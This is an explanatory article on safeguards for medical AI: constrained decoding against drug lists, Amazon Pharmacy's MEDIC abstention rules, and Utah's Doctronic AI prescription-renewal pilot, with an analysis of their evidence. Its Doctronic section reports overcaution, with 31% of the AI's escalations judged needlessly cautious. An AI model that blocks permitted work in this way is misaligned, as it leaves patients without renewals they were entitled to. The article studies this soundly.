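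Rejecting invalid codes can't make a weak model accurate. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), the software dropped every invalid code, yet the small model Qwen3-4B found only 1.6% of the right codes on one full set of hospital notes with a simple prompt. Training on the task brought most of the improvement.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

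In the systems above, the model can still write an invalid code, which the software then throws away. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing it at all. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) mentions a medical example, a LLaMA model trained on death certificates that could produce only valid ICD-10 codes. For drug names, the method works like this:

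1. The software splits every permitted name into tokens and stores the names as a tree, in which names that begin alike share a branch.
2. Each time the model is about to write a token, the software looks up which tokens continue a branch from the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
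5. It draws a token, moves along the branch, and repeats the process until it reaches the end of a name.

As a formula:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise, where Z = Σ p(w) over all w in A

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, A is the set of tokens allowed at this point, Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and q(v) is the new probability for v.

Suppose the model has written "hydr" in the earlier note about hydroxyzine for itching, and that each possible ending is a single token. In this invented example, it gives "alazine" a probability of 0.46, "oxyzine" 0.30 and "oxazine" 0.24. "Hydroxazine" is not a drug, so the software sets the probability of "oxazine" to zero. Z is then 0.46 + 0.30 = 0.76, and the other two probabilities become 0.46/0.76 ≈ 0.61 and 0.30/0.76 ≈ 0.39.

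The output is now certain to be a real drug. The probability of the right drug has risen from 30% to 39%, but the probability of hydralazine, the wrong one, has risen from 46% to 61%. Previously, the output was visibly wrong in 24% of cases. In most of those cases it is now hydralazine, an error that cannot be detected by checking the output against a list of drug names.

Large lists used to make the method slow. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version accepted at most 1,000 permitted values and Google's Gemini failed at about 120, far fewer than the 74,719 codes in ICD-10-CM. The paper's method prepares a list of 100,000 values in 67 milliseconds.

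Xu and Bouyarmane also measured accuracy, though on everyday tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions. Every constrained answer was valid. On the banking questions, the constraint raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 4.8% to 24.8%, so about three quarters of its valid answers were wrong. On another test, the constraint lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B from 72.4% to 63.0%. Letting that model reason freely first and constraining only its final answer raised its accuracy to 73.8%. For a medical product, this suggests applying the list to the drug field rather than to everything the model writes.

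### How the split into tokens changes the answer

In the example, removing the invented name left the ratio between the two real drugs unchanged because the model chose among all three endings in one step. Usually the choice takes several steps. Suppose the tokenizer splits the names differently, so that after "hydr" the model chooses between "alazine" (0.46) and "ox" (0.54), and after "ox" it chooses between "yzine" and "azine". The full names have the same probabilities as before, since the 0.54 for "ox" is the sum of the probabilities of the two names that contain it (0.30 and 0.24).

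At the first step, both tokens can still lead to a real drug, so the software changes nothing. At the second step it blocks "azine", leaving only "yzine". Hydroxyzine, the right drug, is now the most likely output at 54%, with hydralazine at 46%. If the invented name had been "hydralyzine", which shares its first token with hydralazine, hydralazine would have received 70%. In both cases the invented name's probability goes to the real drug that begins with the same token, regardless of which drug the patient takes.

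*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that the procedure divides the probability of each valid text by the product of all the values of Z along the way. For hydroxyzine, Z is 1 at the first step and 0.30/0.54 at the second, so its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The distortion can be large. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that finds 17 permitted strings equally likely, one starting with 0 and sixteen with 1. Each should come up 1 time in 17, but with token-by-token rescaling, the string that starts with 0 comes up half the time.

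An exact correction would weight each token by the chance that the model will go on to complete a permitted name, but calculating that chance usually takes too much computation. Özgü and colleagues train a small additional model to estimate it. Their method brought the results much closer to the correct probabilities and took at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary constrained decoding, but they tested it on computer code and database queries. A simpler method works for a short formulary: the software computes the model's probability for every complete name on the list and rescales only once. That gives 61% and 39% however the tokenizer splits the names, which removes the distortion but still leaves the wrong drug with the higher probability.

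### Replacing a name with the nearest one on the list

The alternative is to let the model write freely and then replace any unlisted name with the nearest listed one. Nearness can be measured by how many letters have to change. The invented name "hydroxazine" is one letter away from hydroxyzine and two from hydralazine, so it becomes hydroxyzine. "Hydralyzine" becomes hydralazine, which is one letter away, because hydroxyzine is two away. The table compares the methods for "hydroxazine".

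| Method | Hydroxyzine (right) | Hydralazine (wrong) | Non-existent name | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30% | 46% | 24% | 0% |
| Reject unlisted names afterwards | 30% | 46% | 0% | 24% |
| Constrained decoding, each ending one token | 39% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Constrained decoding, "ox" a separate token | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace with the nearest spelling | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

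Rejection gives the right drug least often, but it is the only safeguard in the table that doesn't turn an invented name into a real one by guesswork. If a person can deal with the 24% of cases it leaves blank, rejection seems the safest choice.

Real drug names are often similar. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine have eleven letters each and differ in only three. The FDA recommends printing them as hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine because the capitals draw attention to the difference, which may help a pharmacist but not a list check. Software that replaces names should at least leave the choice to a person when a second listed name is almost as close as the first. That rule would apply to both "hydroxazine" and "hydralyzine".

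"Nearest" can also mean nearest in meaning, measured by the distance between embeddings. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 437 Portuguese phrases that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2, a list of about 1,300 primary care codes. Taking the first search result gave an F1 of 0.80, while GPT-4o without any search results scored 0.43. The best of 33 language models reached 0.87 when choosing from the search results, so most of the benefit came from the search.

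A third option is to send the text back to the model with a request to correct the unknown name. Gangavarapu (2024), in *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI*, built such a system and reports that accuracy on hallucinations rose from 75% to about 93% on test cases generated by another language model. The system also added several other safeguards. On Med-HALT's test of false confidence, accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 46.1%. Neither result measures how often a corrected name was the right one, and a model that first wrote "hydroxazine" could easily correct it to hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine.

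### New drugs and "none of these"

If a new drug is missing from the list, restricting the model as it writes does more harm than checking the text afterward, when a pharmacist could clear up the false alarm in seconds. If hydroxyzine were missing, constrained decoding would block both hydroxyzine and "hydroxazine", leaving hydralazine, a different drug, with a probability of 100%. The model is also forced to choose a listed drug when the note names none but the form requires one.

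The list therefore needs a "none of these" entry that passes the case to a person, and the model has to use it. De Almeida and colleagues told their models to return an empty answer if no search result was good enough, but the models rarely did, and some chose a code for unintelligible text. In about half of the wrong answers, the search results contained no suitable code. The phrase was too vague to have one in 35% of the wrong answers, and the search had missed it in another 16%. Increasing the number of results from ten to 200 only reduced the share of phrases with no suitable code among them from 16% to 13%.

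A builder can also use a low Z as a warning. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* points out that constrained decoding changes the probabilities most when Z is small, meaning that the model gave most of its probability to forbidden text. The software could abstain whenever Z falls below a threshold. This check would miss a model that confidently writes the wrong drug, hydralazine, because Z is then close to 1.

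Shortening the list may do more good. Since the software can now prepare a list in milliseconds, it could make a new one for each note, containing only the drugs named there. For the note about itching, hydroxyzine would be the only possible drug. The constraint then helps make the output faithful to the note as well as valid. But the software has to find every drug name in the note, including misspelled ones, and the list would also include a drug the patient stopped taking last year if the note mentions it. Another model can also produce the shortlist. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a smaller trained model proposes ten codes for each diagnosis, and the system calls a language model only in some cases.

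### Checking the drug against its approved use

The note also includes what the drug is for. Hydralazine is approved for high blood pressure, not itching, so a list of permitted pairs of drug and use would catch an error that a list of drug names would allow.

Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, proposed such a check at Amazon, for a shopping assistant that answers questions about medicines. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use and accounts for up to a fifth of prescriptions, but companies may not promote it for them. The check has four steps:

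1. Correct the spelling in the customer's question.
2. Find the names of products and diseases in the model's answer.
3. Match them to the nearest entries in the FDA's database of more than 147,000 product labels, by the distance between embeddings.
4. If the answer mentions a disease that is not among the product's approved uses, ask a second language model whether the answer recommends the product for it. If so, flag the answer.

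The software enforces the central rule strictly, but the steps around it can go wrong. If the software misses a disease name in step 2, or matches it to the wrong entry in step 3, it applies the rule to the wrong pair.

For the test, Lopez-Martinez chose 35 drugs with 143 known off-label uses and generated 14,300 questions about them. The check flagged 15.4% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. People then labelled a random sample of 2,000 answers. According to their labels, 85.75% of the flags were right, and the check caught 80.47% of the off-label recommendations. If the sample is representative, the full set had about 310 false alarms and 460 missed recommendations.

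Those questions were designed to provoke off-label advice, so ordinary customers would receive less of it. By these figures, the check flags about 2.6% of harmless answers. If 1% of everyday answers contained an off-label recommendation, only about one in four flagged answers would contain one.

A builder could also enforce the pairs while the model writes, but the result would depend on whether the model writes the drug or its use first. If it writes the use first and takes "itching" from the note, the software can forbid hydralazine. If it writes the drug first and wrongly picks hydralazine, the software will forbid "itching" and push the model towards "high blood pressure". The summary would then contain two false statements that support each other, and a reader would be less likely to notice either error.

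Even a perfect check of drug-use pairs would not show whether the treatment is right for the patient. The off-label uses in the test include prazosin for nightmares in post-traumatic stress disorder, which a doctor may have good reasons to prescribe. A summary that left it out, or changed the reason to high blood pressure, would falsify the record. Blocking such an answer makes sense for a shop that must not promote off-label use, but in a hospital's notes a mismatch should only prompt a comparison with the source. The proposal also doesn't check the patient's age or sex, the dose, or contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe for a patient), so an approved drug for an approved use can pass at ten times the right dose.

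## Amazon Pharmacy: stopping when a dosing instruction conflicts with the drug catalogue

Amazon Pharmacy, an American online pharmacy, has software called MEDIC ("medication direction copilot") that drafts the dosing instruction for a patient's medicine. If the draft conflicts with the pharmacy's drug catalogue, MEDIC stops and a technician writes the instruction by hand. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2024), by Amazon staff and academic colleagues, describes the system. The paper's tests give unusually clear evidence of how much a system can gain by leaving its hardest cases to people.

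### From the doctor's text to the patient's label

American doctors now send most prescriptions electronically, but they often type the directions as free text. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* found up to 832 different wordings of a single instruction. More than one in ten electronic prescriptions had a problem in the directions that pharmacy staff would probably have to ring the doctor about or fix by hand.

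A pharmacy technician rewrites the doctor's text as a standard instruction that a patient can follow. In an example from *Pharmacy in the Cloud*, a post by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, "1 tab PO 8am and 1 tab PO 8pm" becomes "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice daily at 8 am and 8 pm".

A pharmacist then compares the instruction with the prescription and checks for interactions with the patient's other drugs. If something is wrong, the pharmacist sends the instruction back to the technician. This counts as a near miss because the error didn't reach the patient. Methotrexate capsules, for example, are sometimes prescribed once a week, and a technician who types "daily" could cause a fatal shortage of blood cells if no one catches the error.

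MEDIC suggests an instruction as soon as the technician opens the prescription, and warns the technician if the typed instruction seems to differ from the doctor's. The pharmacist checks the result in every case.

### Three stages

MEDIC produces a suggestion in three stages:

1. **Normalise.** Hundreds of fixed rules expand abbreviations and clean up the doctor's text.
2. **Extract.** A small model finds the verb, dose, route and frequency, and up to five kinds of extra information, such as the reason for taking the drug.
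3. **Assemble.** The software fills some gaps from the catalogue, puts the parts in a fixed order, and checks whether any of five rules tells it to stop.

The second stage uses DistilBERT, which labels words already in the text rather than writing new ones, so it can miss or mislabel a dose but can't make one up. The team trained it to extract what the doctor wrote, even when the doctor was wrong, so that the third stage could look for errors.

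Pharmacy specialists labelled about 1,000 real directions for training, and the team recombined their parts into 10,000 artificial ones. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 items. The team had built these test directions from the same patterns and phrases as the training directions, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately the model labels real prescriptions.

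### The catalogue and the five rules

The catalogue combines three sources. The first is RxNorm, whose weekly updates can lag behind new drug approvals, so the software also collects new products daily from OpenFDA, the FDA's public data service. Together these two cover about 99% of the drugs Amazon Pharmacy handles. The third source is Amazon's own catalogue, which pharmacists and technicians maintain.

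For each drug, the combined catalogue lists the ingredients, strength and form. It also records which parts an instruction must contain and, for some of them, the expected value, such as "chew" instead of "take". MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of these conditions holds:

1. An extracted value conflicts with the catalogue.
2. The model has found more than one value for the same part.
3. There is a dose but no verb, and the drug needs one.
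4. There is no frequency.
5. There is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule.

Under the first rule, MEDIC discards everything the model extracted from a direction when the output conflicts with the drug catalogue. For example, if the model extracts the verb "apply" for a tablet, it may have misread the whole direction, and the dose could be wrong too, so correcting the verb might not be enough.

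The table shows how this would work for two invented directions for hydroxyzine 25 mg tablets. TID means three times a day, and the catalogue is assumed to contain the verb "take" and the route "by mouth".

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's text | 1 tab PO TID for itching | Apply TID for itching |
| Verb | Missing, so the catalogue adds "take" | "Apply", which conflicts with "take" |
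| Dose | 1 tablet | Missing |
| Route | By mouth | Missing, so the catalogue adds "by mouth" |
| Frequency | Three times daily | Three times daily |
| Result | Take 1 tablet by mouth three times daily for itching | No suggestion (rules 1 and 5) |

In the second case, the doctor may have meant to prescribe an anti-itch cream and picked the wrong product. Software that changed "apply" to "take" would hide the mistake, but a technician or pharmacist who sees the original text can ask the doctor.

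The rules can't catch an error that doesn't conflict with the catalogue. Suppose a doctor writes "daily" for methotrexate by mistake. The catalogue has expected values for only some parts of an instruction, and if it has none for the frequency of methotrexate, MEDIC will suggest the daily dose. The instruction would be valid and faithful to the prescription but could kill the patient. Only the technician and the pharmacist could then stop it.

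### The test on 1,200 prescriptions

The team compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole instruction. They trained the first, T5 (the predecessor of the mT5 model that GSK used), on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and approved instructions. The second, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, received at most ten such pairs as examples in its prompt. Experts read the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them. Amazon keeps its error rates confidential, so the paper gives only ratios.

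T5 had 51% more near misses than MEDIC overall, but 42% fewer in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC made a suggestion.

To see how both can be true, suppose MEDIC had 10 near misses. They were all in cases it answered, since a missing suggestion can't contain an error. T5 then had 15.1, of which 5.8 (0.58 × 10) were in the cases MEDIC answered and the other 9.3 were in the cases it declined.

| System | Near misses where MEDIC answered | Near misses where MEDIC declined | Total |
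|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| T5 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| T5, but only where MEDIC answered | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

T5 was therefore better at writing instructions, and MEDIC had better results only because its rules stopped it from making suggestions in the hard cases. The last row suggests that a pharmacy could do better than with either system alone by using MEDIC's rules to decide whether to make a suggestion and T5 to write it. Running both would take little more than a second per prescription.

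The rules were also good at finding hard cases. About 62% of T5's near misses were in the fifth of cases that MEDIC declined, so T5's error rate was about six times as high there as in the other cases. This ratio is very rough, because Amazon rounded the share of cases that MEDIC did not decline to the nearest multiple of 20%, which gave 80%. If the true share was between 70% and 90%, the ratio was between about 4 and 14.

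The confidence intervals are also wide, from 1.03 to 2.31 for the overall ratio and from 0.33 to 0.92 for the cases that MEDIC answered. At the most extreme combinations of these values, the 9.3 could be as low as 1 or as high as 20.

The zero in MEDIC's row also makes it look better than it was, because technicians still had to write those instructions and would have made some mistakes. If those instructions had contained more than 5.1 near misses, MEDIC and the technicians together would have done worse than T5's unedited suggestions.

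The test also did not show that MEDIC is better than T5 at preventing serious harm. Pharmacists who reviewed the near misses found few severe ones from either system and no significant difference between them. Claude produced 4.38 times as many near misses as MEDIC and 5.87 times as many severe ones. In one case it added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could be lethal.

However, MEDIC could look up each drug in the catalogue, while Claude's prompt contained only the doctor's directions, so Claude often had to guess whether the drug was a tablet. When the team added catalogue data to the prompts in a small side test, Claude, ChatGPT4 and Google's Gemini Pro all improved. These models date from 2023, and a current model with the same data would very probably do better. Amazon's 2025 conference talk, *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy* by Chen and Pais, repeats the old ratios without testing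 newer models.

### When should a system abstain?

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. Usually the software calculates an uncertainty score for each case and answers only if the score is below a threshold. A more cautious system answers a smaller share of cases, called its coverage, but can also have a lower selective risk, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines as the average loss over the cases that the system answers. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the selective risk is the error rate among the answers.

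According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the classical theory goes back to work by Chow in 1970, which weighs the cost of an error against the cost of refusing to answer. In the simplest version, an error costs C, passing the case to a person costs c, and the answer has a probability p of being wrong. The system should abstain when

p × C > c, or p > c / C

If correcting an error takes 20 minutes and typing an instruction takes one, the system should abstain whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. A methotrexate error could kill the patient, so the threshold for that drug should be far lower.

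A reliable value for p is hard to get. T5 produced a confidence score, but it was misleadingly high in the cases where T5 did badly, so the team couldn't use it to decide when to abstain.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, some of which lacked details needed to answer them. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain, and larger models or more elaborate prompts helped little. Adding "abstain" to the list of answers helped more. These results support using rules outside the model, as MEDIC does, at least where someone can write good ones.

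Another approach is to train a separate model to predict errors. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) describes how the French company Posos did this for software that turns dosing directions into structured data. The researchers labelled 600 of the software's outputs as right or wrong and trained a confidence score on them. When the score is below 0.8, the system sends the case to a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and keeps whichever output scores higher.

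The combination got 91% of cases entirely right, compared with 85% for the original software and 84% for Gemini. The test had only 129 cases, so the gain over the original software is about eight cases. Because the system always produces an answer, about one output in 11 contains an error. In one case, Gemini converted two capsules "in the morning and in the evening" to two capsules once a day, which halved the daily dose. A second model saves labour, but I would still want a person to check the cases where both models have low confidence.

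Passing a case to a person also has risks. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead them, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its predictions.

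Hiding those predictions and telling clinicians that the model "defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians then missed more treatments that patients needed than they did without any AI. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not.

A missing suggestion may do less harm in a pharmacy, because the technician has to write an instruction anyway. The Amazon paper doesn't report how often technicians made mistakes when MEDIC declined to make a suggestion.

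### The live test

Amazon then replaced an older system in its working pharmacy, which combined rules with machine learning, with MEDIC. The rate of near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval, 26% to 40%). Technicians accepted suggestions 28.5% more often and edited the accepted ones 44.3% less often. Coverage rose by 18.3%, so MEDIC abstained less than the older system despite its five rules.

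This test avoids the main flaw in the comparison on 1,200 prescriptions, because the near-miss rate includes instructions that technicians wrote without a suggestion. But the team compared one period with another instead of assigning prescriptions at random. The interval accounts for chance but not for changes between the two periods, such as new staff or a different mix of prescriptions. The team also reviewed bad suggestions and used the findings to update the catalogue and retrain the model, so MEDIC changed during the test. Since its suggestions and warnings were in use at the same time, the 33% doesn't show how much the stopping rules contributed.

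A fall in near misses can also mean that more errors are reaching patients, because an error counts as a near miss only if the pharmacist catches it. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and the pharmacist catches 90, so ten reach patients. If MEDIC cuts the errors to 67 and the pharmacist still catches 90% of them, there are about 60 near misses and about seven errors reach patients. Near misses would also fall to 60 if technicians still made 100 errors but the pharmacist, now used to tidy instructions, caught only 60 of them. In that case, 40 errors would reach patients.

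Nothing suggests that Amazon's pharmacists became so careless, but the near-miss rate alone can't rule it out. The paper argues that near misses have similar causes to the errors that reach patients, and the study's Stanford co-author Mohsen Bayati calls them a "proxy for errors" in Stanford's *AI 'copilot' reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025). That headline claims more than the evidence shows, as do Chen and Pais when they describe the result as a 33% reduction in "medication direction errors". Westbrook, Wabe and Raban are more cautious in their *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Using AI to improve medication safety* (2024), and argue that reducing medication errors for patients will take more far-reaching interventions.

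Near misses are still a much better measure than BLEU, the translation score used in the GSK study. T5 scored slightly higher than MEDIC on BLEU even though it had more near misses. An instruction that says "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours" can score highly on BLEU, although the patient would receive a third of the intended daily dose.

### Warning technicians about their own errors

The team tested the warnings by running MEDIC on 795 past near misses, and it flagged 95.1% of them. It was worse at finding wrong verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue lacked some of the necessary data.

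The paper says that live performance differed from this figure because of unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data, but it doesn't give a live detection rate. The 33% fall in near misses suggests that the warnings worked less well in practice. If MEDIC had caught 95% of technicians' errors and the technicians had always corrected them, near misses should have fallen by far more than a third, unless the old system was already preventing most of them. Technicians may have ignored some of the warnings.

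The 95.1% figure also does not measure false alarms. All 795 cases contained an error, so a program that flagged every instruction would have scored 100%. Because pharmacists had caught all of these errors, the test included none of the errors that pharmacists miss, which are the ones that reach patients.

### Harder prescriptions and other pharmacies

The study covers only "single-line" directions, which have one value for each part and make up more than 98% of the directions at Amazon Pharmacy. "Take one tablet by mouth in the morning and two tablets before bedtime" has two doses, so the second rule should stop it. Such directions are more error-prone than simple ones, and MEDIC leaves them to the technician. The study also left out faxed and phoned-in prescriptions, which are more error-prone too.

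Amazon has since automated more of this work. In a post, AWS describes software that reads faxed prescriptions and matches each drug to Amazon's catalogue. AWS says this has reduced errors but gives no figures.

Other large pharmacy companies have built similar tools. CVS Health, which has about 9,000 pharmacies, announced in June 2026 that it uses open-source language models to interpret doctors' directions, and that pharmacists keep the final say. The announcement doesn't include an error rate or the share of prescriptions that the system leaves to staff. Optum Rx, a pharmacy benefits company, also has a tool that standardises directions, according to Becker's *How Optum Rx uses AI to boost pharmacy efficiency*. The 99.998% accuracy that the article reports for Optum's home-delivery pharmacies relates to a different system, which photographs the pills in each bottle to check that they match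 the prescription.

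## Utah: an AI that may renew only listed prescriptions

In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing a chatbot that is meant to eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at the case. Amazon's software, by contrast, drafts instructions for a prescription that a doctor has already signed. The main safeguard in Utah is a formulary, which limits the AI to renewing drugs on a list attached to Doctronic's agreement with the state. The state announced the pilot in January 2026, and seven months later doctors were still checking every renewal.

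### What the state waived

American states generally let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules so that companies can test AI products, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still says "draft".

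Utah's licensing division promised that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals. The AI may extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. Under the agreement, the division won't discipline physicians who only lend their names to the AI's renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that clause.

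Patients keep their right to sue, but in May 2026 the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for the pilot. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, lists clearer terms on liability among the pilot's improvements.

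### The list of 192 drugs

Doctronic proposed a list of commonly prescribed drugs, and several Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed it with the licensing division. They recommended removing some riskier drugs, and the company did so before the launch, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The signed list has 192 entries, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

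The memorandum excludes four groups of drugs: controlled substances, injectables, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and short courses of antibiotics. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle calls leaving out injectables a deliberate safety decision. The office gives no separate reason for excluding antibiotics, but an infection last winter is little evidence of whether a patient needs the same drug now.

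The list restricts which prescriptions the AI may renew, but not what it tells patients, so the chatbot could still give a patient false information about a side effect. It isn't allowed to renew methotrexate, a risky drug that isn't on the list, however persuasive the patient or confident the model. The agreement doesn't describe how the software enforces this rule, though the office's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances.

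The protection is much weaker for drugs on the list. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are both listed, so the list would not catch a mix-up between them. Each entry gives a name, a class and one or two diagnoses, but usually no strength or form and never a maximum length of treatment. The US label for ketorolac, a painkiller, limits tablets to five days, but the AI's shortest renewal is 30 days, so some other check would have to stop that renewal.

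The original list also included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence. The state had promised that the AI would not handle addictive substances. The office has since removed butalbital.

### From the request to the pharmacy

Schedule B of the agreement sets out the steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
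2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the patient's name with the verified identity. If it can't read or match them, it turns the patient away.
3. The software looks up the latest prescription through Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that the patient should have had.
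5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Steps 2 and 3 would probably catch a swap between hydralazine and hydroxyzine, because the bottle and the dispensing record both name the drug. These checks are strict, provided the software reads the photograph correctly. Steps 4 and 5 are less strict because they depend on the patient's answers and the model's judgement. A second language model also reviews every conversation, but Schedule B gives no error rate for it.

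The AI must abstain and pass the case to a physician when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication from the drug, or when the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. Schedule B doesn't define those thresholds. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point.

### Three review phases

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
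|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, but afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

From phase 2 onwards, a patient could take a wrongly renewed drug before any physician has seen the case, and in phase 3 a physician may never see it. If ten renewals in a month were dangerous, a random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%. Even when sampling reveals a problem, it can't prevent most individual errors.

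The original rule for leaving phase 1 had a serious gap. Even if the AI made no errors in 250 independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. Those cases might also include hardly any of the riskier drugs. Only five of the 192 entries are in the class that prevents blood clots, and a good record with allergy tablets would be almost no evidence that the AI handles those five safely.

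The office has since tightened the rule. Each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so if these are the groups, the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions. But the rule now counts prescriptions instead of patients. Pavelle reports that many patients come back for a second or third drug, and the office learns less from several renewals for one person than from the same number for different people.

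Schedule B also doesn't set a passing mark for the things Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI.

### The first five months

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, with Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz among its authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and the study found no hallucinations. But the visits were not prescription renewals, and with no hallucinations found in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

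The pilot produced more relevant evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the results from its first five months, which the state published in May 2026. Both articles give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The last column of the table below applies the percentages to 1,000 requests.

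| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of those recommendations | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 6% (97% minus 91%) | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 3% | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician found this appropriate | 69% of those escalations | 193 |
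| Physician found this too cautious | 31% | 87 |

If the state had in fact counted only 250 requests, there would have been about five recommendations out of 180 that neither physician agreed with. The true share of such recommendations could then be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. Their employer benefits if they agree with the AI, and automation bias may also make them more likely to agree. When they didn't approve a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at the case and usually decided that the AI had gathered enough information.

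The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the cases that the first had approved. If second physicians had reviewed those too, and had been exactly as strict as the first ones, they should have objected to about 43 of the 655 approvals, the same number as they approved after a first physician had objected. Both physicians would then have approved about 612 of the 720 recommendations, or 85%. The agreement rate is therefore 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% if only one physician reviews each case, and about 85% if both must approve.

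The state's slides report that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This fits the estimate above that two physicians would agree in 88% of cases. Such agreement doesn't show that the renewals were right, because the physicians judged them on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a failing kidney, the AI and both physicians could agree on the wrong answer.

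After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its physicians as none to minor-to-moderate. Since a physician had to authorise every renewal, this record is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office believes the safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users.

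The office welcomes the AI's caution and isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If all 87 overcautious escalations became approvals and nothing else changed, the AI would recommend renewal in 81% of cases instead of 72%. But with a looser threshold, the AI would probably also recommend renewal in some of the 193 cases that did need a physician. The five-month results would also no longer apply to the system in use.

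### The medical board asks for a halt

Utah's medical licensing board advises the state on regulating doctors. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share results with the board.

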